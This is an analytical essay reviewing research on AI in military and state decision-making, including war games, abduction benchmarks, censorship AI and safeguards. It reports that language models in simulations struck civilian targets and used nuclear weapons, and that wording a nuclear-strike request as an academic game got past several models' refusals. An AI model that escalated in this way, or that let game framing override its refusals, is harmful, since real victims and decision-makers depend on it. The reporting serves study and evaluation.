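In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) doubts that AI can estimate the probabilities needed to apply two principles of just war thinking, although both principles seem well suited to calculation. The first is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is that it should avoid a limited strike that is likely to escalate. He admits that people have a dismal record of judging both risks. Governments often overestimate their chances of success, and in February 2022 Russian and Western experts alike expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly.

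Success in strategic decisions has no fixed meaning. Ukraine could define it as surviving as an independent country, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or retaking Crimea as well. When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a forecast of swift military victory would have been correct, yet the Libyan state collapsed afterwards. This objection is about utility, or how much a government values each outcome. Once a government has said what it wants, forecasters can estimate its chances of getting it. In 2011, for example, NATO could have asked how likely Libya was to have a single government five years later.

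Renic also argues that will, morale and luck cannot be measured. The Global Firepower ranking compares 145 armed forces by factors such as equipment, money and geography, none of which shows whether soldiers will keep fighting. His point applies less to a language model, which could also process interviews with the soldiers.

People can estimate useful odds even when luck affects the outcome, as insurers do. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about war in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They point out that even weather, which obeys known physical laws and is measured constantly, can be forecast reliably only about a week ahead. They also cite research finding that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

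The odds of escalation are especially hard to check. Suppose the foreign minister scores striking a guilty neighbour at −10 because she sees a 5 per cent chance of a war that she scores at −200. If the chance is actually 15 per cent, the strike scores −30, and she should move the ships (−20) even if she is certain that the neighbour did it. To have a good chance of telling 5 per cent from 15, an analyst would need to know how about 50 similar crises ended. There have not been 50 similar crises, and the leaders in later ones knew about the earlier ones.

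Renic's deeper worry is that AI will change how leaders decide. People often prefer action to inaction, like goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they could stay put. A system that keeps producing options for using force might strengthen this preference. Renic cites the report of 20-second checks in Gaza as evidence, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect because the officers there were choosing targets in a war that had already begun.

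### Reasoning back from a surprise

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a stronger claim, based on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction means expecting a past pattern to continue. If enemy lorries gathered before each of the last nine attacks, an officer can infer that an attack is likely when they gather again. Abduction means finding the most plausible explanation for something that does not fit the pattern. If the lorries gather but then drive away before dawn with their headlights on, the officer has to think of possible explanations, such as a retreat or a trick to make her expect one, and choose the most plausible.

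Hunter and Bowen argue that war requires abduction, whereas machine learning relies on induction, and that induction cannot replace abduction. More data or computing power would therefore not make a machine fit to command a single battle or a whole war.

The weak step in the argument is inferring what a trained system can do from how engineers trained it. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small network that had learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It was trained only on examples, but it learned a general method based on trigonometry. A system trained by induction might likewise learn to form explanations, and only tests can establish whether it has.

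Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no computer program can solve every instance of it. They cite a 2019 proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues that predicting the winner is undecidable for some positions in the card game Magic: The Gathering. A program that always finds the best move in war is surely impossible, since war is more complicated than a card game. But people cannot solve every position either, and a commander only needs to choose better than the enemy.

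In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling its stones, a danger the program failed to detect. This is good evidence that a system that plays brilliantly against familiar strategies can still play badly against an odd one. However, Pelrine had learned the tactic from another computer program, which had found it by searching for weaknesses.

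### Twenty-seven tests of abduction

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 50 problems from each of 27 sets. In one set, the model reads two observations about everyday life and picks the explanation that best connects them. The four larger models were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time. Producing an explanation was harder, and the best score for naming a disease from a written case report was 66 per cent.

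Another test resembled intelligence work more closely. Models had to identify the group behind a series of cyberattacks from evidence that arrived in four to six instalments, naming a suspect after each one. They rarely changed their first answer. This is a fault only when the first answer was wrong, but a commander who receives reports over several days needs an adviser who can abandon a wrong theory. In simulated medical interviews, the models' questions also became less relevant as the conversation went on.

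In these multi-stage tests, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to a minimum where they could not switch it off. They also did not include the most capable models, such as GPT-6 Astra, among the eight they tested. The results may therefore understate what the best systems can do, as Astra's success at working out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests. However, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), an earlier survey led by Salimi, concludes that abduction in language models "remains at an early stage" and that researchers have no widely accepted way to define or measure it.

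### Experts and chatbots in the Taiwan Strait

War games test strategic judgement more directly, but few experiments compare models with people. The main exception is *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), who divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave each team a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams advised the president on how to respond. In the second round, they planned what to do after a new AI weapon had misfired and killed Chinese crew members. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game.

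GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Of the human teams that had taken calming steps in the first round, 65 per cent chose aggressive actions in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. There were only 48 human teams, so the gap between them and GPT-4 could be due to chance. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so the results measure how closely the models resembled experts, not how well they chose.

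Other results bear more directly on judgement. The president's instructions told players to protect American lives first, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. The models turned this rough set of utilities into different actions. Adding the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o only became less likely to hold fire. The models also could not play particular kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. A staff that used such a model to rehearse a particular enemy leader's decisions would have learned very little about him.

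Two later comparisons used simpler games. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models did at least as well as the best standard strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. But the models adapted more slowly than people when an opponent switched strategy midway. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asked people and models to judge how games would turn out. Reasoning models came closer to people's judgements than other models did, but in some games no model reproduced the range of people's opinions.

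### Ninety air wars

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early war game without human players. Language models controlled eight fictional countries, and they tended to build up arms and escalate. Those models are now long out of date, but Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted the experiment to test which targets newer models would choose. In each game, a single model controlled all six fictional countries in an air war lasting 14 turns, choosing up to three of 30 actions for each country every turn. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played 30 games.

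Every model attacked civilian targets, in 5 to 20 of its 30 games. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.5 such strikes per game, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini-2.5 0.9, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear. Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks on similar places. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 early in the games to 27.7 late in them.

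The models could attack a refugee camp because the menu of actions included that option. A competent staff would never offer it, and removing the five civilian targets would have prevented these strikes. The experiment is still a warning, because the models chose civilian targets even though the menu also had plenty of military targets and peaceful actions. But removing civilian targets from a menu protects civilians only if the labels are right, and at Minab the Americans' list described a school as a military site.

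### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

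At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases an accident had worsened a choice by GPT-5.2. Deadlines seemed to make a great difference. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without one and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight.

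The rules may explain much of this. Suppose a player who is about to lose on the last turn cares only about the result, counting victory as 1 and defeat as 0. A nuclear strike with a 20 per cent chance of reversing the result scores 0.2, which beats accepting defeat. If the player also counts nuclear war as −10 and thinks the strike has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, the score falls to −0.8, and accepting defeat is better. A real leader would have to live with the consequences after the deadline. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and some included a warning that the player's opportunity might not come again. But some of the values came from the models themselves. GPT-5.2 tried to restrict its nuclear strikes to military targets, while Gemini threatened to attack cities.

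The games also contain evidence about abduction. In one, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stick to conventional weapons. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. Gemini had projected a pattern forward, a habit that Hunter and Bowen warn about and that also misled Israeli officers before 7 October. In another game, Gemini suggested that its opponent's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real attack. That is a good abductive hypothesis, yet Gemini forecast only a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as Gemini's failure to act on its own insight. The forecast was better than he allows, because GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which an accident turned into war.

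### What a game can show

None of Payne's players were human, so his results cannot show that people would have been more careful under the same rules and deadlines. There is slight evidence that they might have been. Lamparth and colleagues cite John Emery's history of early American war games, in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but Payne points out that they have faced few severe crises and may have been lucky.

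A game provides better evidence when researchers change only one thing. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving nine models the same nine rounds of a crisis and varying only the language of the prompt. Several models had refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do when an officer words the request differently.

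*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and emphasising norms strongly reduced escalation. The probability of the first result arising by chance was below one in 10³⁰⁰, but this is not evidence that the simulation resembles a real alliance.

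People's choices also depend on how a question is worded. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble. When the same programme was described as letting 400 die, only 22 per cent did. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore a poor reason to prefer a human adviser, unless tests show that people are less sensitive in the same crisis. But one person usually words the question for a model, whereas ministers in a cabinet can each put it differently.

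### Whether Hunter and Bowen are right

Hunter and Bowen's strict claim does not hold, because current language models can produce explanations for surprising facts and choose between them, often correctly. They gained this ability through more data, more computing power and better training. Hunter and Bowen could reply that the models only imitate explanations they have read. Their claim would then be about what happens inside machines rather than what machines can decide, and a commander mainly needs to know whether the explanation is right.

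It is still plausible that present AI systems are not ready to command. The models in *AbductionBench* rarely gave up a first theory, and those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma were slower than people to notice a change in their opponent. Commanders need to be able to do both, often with evidence that someone has faked. These results are reasons to doubt that present systems are ready, but not that later ones could be. Researchers could test this by giving officers and the strongest models the same misleading reports, one day's worth at a time, and recording how long each takes to abandon the wrong explanation.

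## What reliance on data-driven AI means for states

How long a government holds on to a wrong explanation depends on both its software and whether people who know better will contradict it. Dictators are at a disadvantage here because people who fear punishment often keep their opinions to themselves.

Suppose 300 people in a town are angry with the government, and one in ten of them complains online. A model that tracks anger by counting complaints gets a count of 30. The police then arrest some of the people who complained. The arrests raise the number of angry people to 400, but only one in twenty of them now dares to complain, so the model's count falls to 20 even though more people are angry.

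### Censors who run out of examples

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would help dictators by letting them gather and process all their information in one place. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) took the opposite view, arguing that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

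A ruler who sends extra police to a province he believes is disloyal can create the same feedback loop as predictive policing, but in an autocracy fewer people can safely point it out. Officials whose careers depend on the figures also have a reason to falsify them. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from Eddie Yang.

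Chinese platforms have too many users for human reviewers alone, so WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have adopted AI to find and remove sensitive posts, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports. This software needs examples of forbidden speech, but censors have already deleted many of them, and fear keeps people from posting more. To study the software, Yang scored 10 million Weibo posts with a real model from a Chinese social media company. The AI became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Farrell adds that training on more censored posts hardly helped, while training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, helped significantly.

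This is good evidence that repression can damage a censor's software, but weaker evidence that AI leaves dictators ignorant, because Yang tested how well software finds dangerous posts, not what rulers believe. The censors could also repair some of the damage with foreign data. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies make repressive AI more useful, while censorship and propaganda in autocracies influence the AI that democracies build. An intelligence service that asks a language model about Chinese public opinion may get an answer that Chinese censors helped to shape.

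*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) uses Margaret Roberts's division of censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear would remove complaints from a model's data, friction would keep people from learning what they might complain about, and flooding would add praise that perhaps nobody believes. How much people hide also varies between autocracies. In the World Values Survey, people in China avoid questions about their rulers unusually often, but people in most autocracies do not.

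Dictators also misjudged their subjects and enemies long before AI. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how even a perfectly rational ruler can do this. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes more mistakes. AI could make those mistakes look more objective, but neither this model nor Yang's test shows how much difference that would make.

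### Identifying a protester

The police can identify protesters without knowing why they are protesting. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. The study covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest, local governments bought more facial recognition, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The spending also stimulated innovation, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*, and so helped to improve the tools used for repression.

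The episodes of unrest came from GDELT, a database built from news reports. If a city that buys cameras also puts more pressure on journalists, some of the apparent decline in protest could be a decline in reporting. Even so, the study is serious evidence against the view that AI will weaken dictators.

Its findings are compatible with Yang's. People can hide their opinions more easily than their faces, and a camera can identify a protester whatever she has posted online. A regime could therefore become better at stopping protests while learning less about what caused them. Every protest it prevents removes a warning about an unpopular policy, and seven years of data cannot show how long a regime can survive without such warnings.

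### Why democracies correct some errors late

In a democracy, journalists can report the government's mistakes, citizens can sue it and voters can replace it. Official statisticians can publish figures that embarrass ministers. Autocrats have a reason to suppress such figures, because research cited in *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) found that publishing credible economic data can help people organise protests. American Scientist's *Pandemic Data Collection in Authoritarian Regimes* notes that Tanzania stopped reporting pandemic data in May 2020.

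Many of the best-documented failures of government data come from democracies, partly because democracies hold inquiries. A list of known scandals will therefore make a government that investigates itself look worse than one that does not.

Corrections can take years, as they did for income averaging in Australia and childcare benefits in the Netherlands. Most victims had little money or influence, and many could not have known that thousands of others had received similar letters.

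Secrecy makes correction harder. Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of 'intelligence–AI'*, argues that secrecy prevents outsiders from reviewing an intelligence agency's AI and discourages reflection inside the agency. Buying from private companies can add to the secrecy. In 2020 the news site Vice revealed that the US military had a contract with Babel Street, whose Locate X product collects people's locations from ordinary apps. Carugati, Loyle and Steinberg, in *The Sensitive Politics Of Information For Digital States*, write that these apps included a storm tracker and a Muslim dating app, and argue that such arrangements make it unclear who is accountable.

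Democracies therefore probably have their largest advantage in welfare, where victims can vote, compare letters and find a lawyer. Their advantage is much smaller in war, where the files are secret and many victims are foreigners. The Pentagon, for example, was slow to explain the strike on Minab.

Even a government that wants to assign blame may struggle to do so. Pfaff points out that if the army holds commanders responsible for everything they should have known, they may avoid useful systems they do not fully understand. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, they can use the software's opacity as an excuse.

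### More data and more to lose

Intelligence agencies already collect more than their staff can read. Bellaby describes AI as a promised solution to this problem, but faster processing also makes it worthwhile to collect more. EMBERS, an American forecasting programme, could take in up to 2,000 messages a second. It also used satellite weather data, cancelled restaurant bookings and Google Flu Trends. Extra sources can bring their own errors, as the record of Google Flu Trends shows.

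The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy adds to the pressure by requiring officials to justify a refusal to share data. International rankings may add to it too. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that a widely cited index rates governments' readiness for AI partly by how much data is available, a measure that includes mobile phone and internet use. A government that wants a better ranking has a reason to gather data whether or not anyone needs it.

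Chatham House argues that more data is not always useful, because data must match the task. Two findings support this. The models did worse on images from new hospitals, and the Dutch birth forecasts hardly improved beyond a certain amount of data. But Chatham House goes too far when it suggests that for a sufficiently complex task "all data are 'garbage'". Developers trained today's language models on huge amounts of messy text, and some of these models now forecast events about as well as skilled people.

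"The limits of datafication" makes a stronger argument about risk. Microsoft withdrew a public collection of millions of photographs of about 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists, after it emerged that surveillance companies had used it. The withdrawal could not delete other people's copies. Criminals can steal a database or plant false entries in it, and a later government can use it for purposes its creators would have rejected.

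These risks exist even if the AI never works. If B is the benefit of a working system, p the chance that it will work and C the expected cost of leaks and misuse, collecting the data is worthwhile only if

p × B > C

Suppose a fraud model would save €10 million if it worked, and the expected cost of holding the data is €3 million. If the model is certain to work, the government should collect the data. If it has a one in four chance of working, the expected saving is €2.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the government should not collect the data. The Dutch and Australian scandals suggest that the cost of holding data can be very large.

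The same test can favour collecting data. Ethiopia's government knew exactly why it wanted tax records when it introduced digital filing. Carugati and colleagues report that income tax revenue then rose by 12 per cent and value-added tax revenue by 48 per cent, though other changes may have contributed.

### Two alarm systems facing each other

A state's errors become more dangerous when its rival also relies on fast automated assessments. Suppose one state's software classifies a neighbour's naval exercise as preparation for an attack, and the state raises its military readiness by 10 points on some scale. The neighbour's software detects this, and the neighbour raises its own readiness by k points for every point it sees. The first state responds in the same way. If k is less than 1, the total rise on both sides is

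10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k)

The total is 20 points if k is 0.5 and 100 points if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the increases never stop by themselves, even though neither state wants a war and the first increase was a mistake.

Faster software leaves people less time to interrupt an exchange between two states' automated systems. Leaders who first speak by telephone after a day will have missed two rounds if each response takes 12 hours, and 144 if each takes ten minutes. Both systems may also have learned from data recorded when officers made these decisions without AI. Once both states automate, each side's past behaviour becomes a poorer guide to what it will do next.

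In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. An article in Foreign Affairs argues that people should keep control of nuclear early warning until engineers can prevent AI from generating false information or treating false signals as real. Petrov's case supports this, but the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode a system that was right. Better software could also prevent the exchange by identifying the exercise as an exercise.

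Confidence-building measures are steps that make states more predictable to one another. During the Cold War they included direct telephone lines, invitations to watch military exercises and rules for warships that met at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) presents proposals from a workshop hosted by OpenAI and a research group at Berkeley. A hotline would let leaders intervene sooner in a crisis. If states regularly shared reports of AI failures, a government that blamed its software for an alarming move would be easier to believe. Participants also proposed publishing descriptions of what models can and cannot do, marking AI-generated content, rehearsing crises together, looking for faults in one another's models, and sharing datasets and test results.

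States have long experience with hotlines and observers, but the versions for AI were only proposals. A state that shares tests also reveals where its software fails, which shows an enemy how to deceive it. Shoker and colleagues think that states can cooperate on safety without giving away what makes their models perform well. This seems plausible for a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb, but much less so for software that recognises tanks.

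### Keeping the records true

A state can also reduce its own errors without an agreement with anyone else. It could put expiry dates on records to deal with lost or outdated information. Suppose an army has files on 2,000 sites and enough staff to recheck 200 a year. If every file expires after a year, 90 per cent will be expired at any time, and commanders will soon ignore the label. The army would do better to give a short expiry date to buildings that often change use and a long one to airfields. It could also block any strike that relies on an expired file until someone has rechecked the file. The alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed before the strike on Minab were a weaker version of this remedy, because they left the commanders free to go ahead.

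Linked databases would help when one office has information that another needs, provided that the offices share corrections as well as records. The European Union's plan to connect its border databases is not yet evidence that such links improve decisions.

Neither remedy helps with facts that nobody has recorded. A state needs human sources and regional experts to learn those. The evidence for this is mostly individual cases, such as the Marines in Nawa and the Shin Bet's admission that it had gaps in its human sources in Gaza, rather than controlled comparisons. But trust takes a long time to build, so a state that dismisses its experts cannot quickly replace them in a crisis.

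### Catching a model that has stopped working

Other remedies deal with models that fail when the world changes or people respond to measurement. Engineers can monitor for shifts in the data by comparing new inputs with the training data, and Pfaff suggests recording how often a model receives inputs outside its training data. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser and colleagues tested several checks of this kind on altered sets of images. The best one compared a classifier's outputs on old and new images, but none of these checks would detect the ammunition in the bread vans.

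Independent measurement can detect that kind of change if the people being assessed do not control the measurement. In practice, official figures exposed the errors in Google Flu Trends, and a pilot exposed those in Amsterdam's welfare model.

Random audits are much better at measuring common errors than at finding rare ones. If 5 targets in a list of 1,000 are wrong, an audit of 100 random targets has a 59 per cent chance of missing them all. If 100 are wrong, the audit will almost certainly find several.

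A system can also withhold an answer when its confidence is low. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv showed that an image classifier could keep its error rate to 2 per cent by leaving about 40 per cent of the pictures unanswered, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the classifier's five highest-ranked labels. This works only for pictures like those in the tests. The Air Force's missile detector was overconfident, so it would have kept answering. Pfaff gives another example, the planning assistant Scale Donovan, which cannot calculate how fast troops can cross terrain and would produce a guess if asked.

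### Marking what a chatbot wrote

The simplest proposal for keeping officials from trusting AI output too much is to mark AI-written passages in reports, which might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship. The mark should also name the person who checked the claim, because many AI-written sentences are true and readers soon ignore a general warning.

Analysts may forget to apply such marks, so developers have tried to automate them. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported testing a hidden statistical pattern in nearly 20 million answers from the chatbot Gemini. The pattern did not noticeably reduce the quality of the answers, though thorough rewriting can remove it. The trial did not test whether officials make better decisions when they see such a mark.

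### What *Fighting with Data* recommends

Pfaff is more hopeful than most critics because he thinks AI changes how a staff divides its work, as well as how fast it works. He watched the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI in targeting for four years. Machines took over much of the sorting and matching of reports, which left officers more time to interpret them. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can often solve a puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, but it may not solve a mystery, such as what the enemy intends. AI can still help with mysteries by suggesting possibilities and pointing out contradictions. He expects the army that adapts fastest to have the advantage, even if another army decides faster.

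*Fighting with Data* makes four recommendations. Armies should judge systems by how well they suit their users and surroundings, not by accuracy alone. Operators, developers and the army's institutions should continually check whether a system still matches reality. Designers should specify in advance which decisions need human judgement, especially when the facts are uncertain and the stakes are strategic. The army should develop ways to measure "fit" and "cognitive resonance".

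Pfaff divides fit into representational, inferential and adaptive fit. Representational fit means a system shows the battlefield accurately, including the gaps in its information. Inferential fit means its hypotheses explain the evidence. To assess this, an officer might list several hypotheses and score how much of what the army has observed each one explains, leaves out or contradicts. Adaptive fit means decisions improve as results come in. Staffs would repeat the scoring in every cycle of an operation and track how the scores change.

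The monograph proposes these measures but reports no trial of them. One of them, measuring cognitive resonance, could also do harm. Pfaff takes the term from Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that had told Israeli officers in 2023 that Hamas wanted calm would have scored close to 1, as would one that confirmed a dictator's fantasies. Pfaff tells soldiers to challenge what the machine produces, but a score for agreement rewards the opposite. An army would learn more by recording how often a system contradicted its users and turned out to be right.

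He also warns that a successful tool can destroy what it depends on. His example is the Natufian people of the ancient Middle East, who hunted only male gazelles, so that the herd would keep breeding, and chose the largest. The remaining small males fathered small offspring, and eventually the herd no longer provided enough meat. Similarly, an army that cuts its regional experts because a language model can summarise their reports may have few reports left to summarise within a few years.
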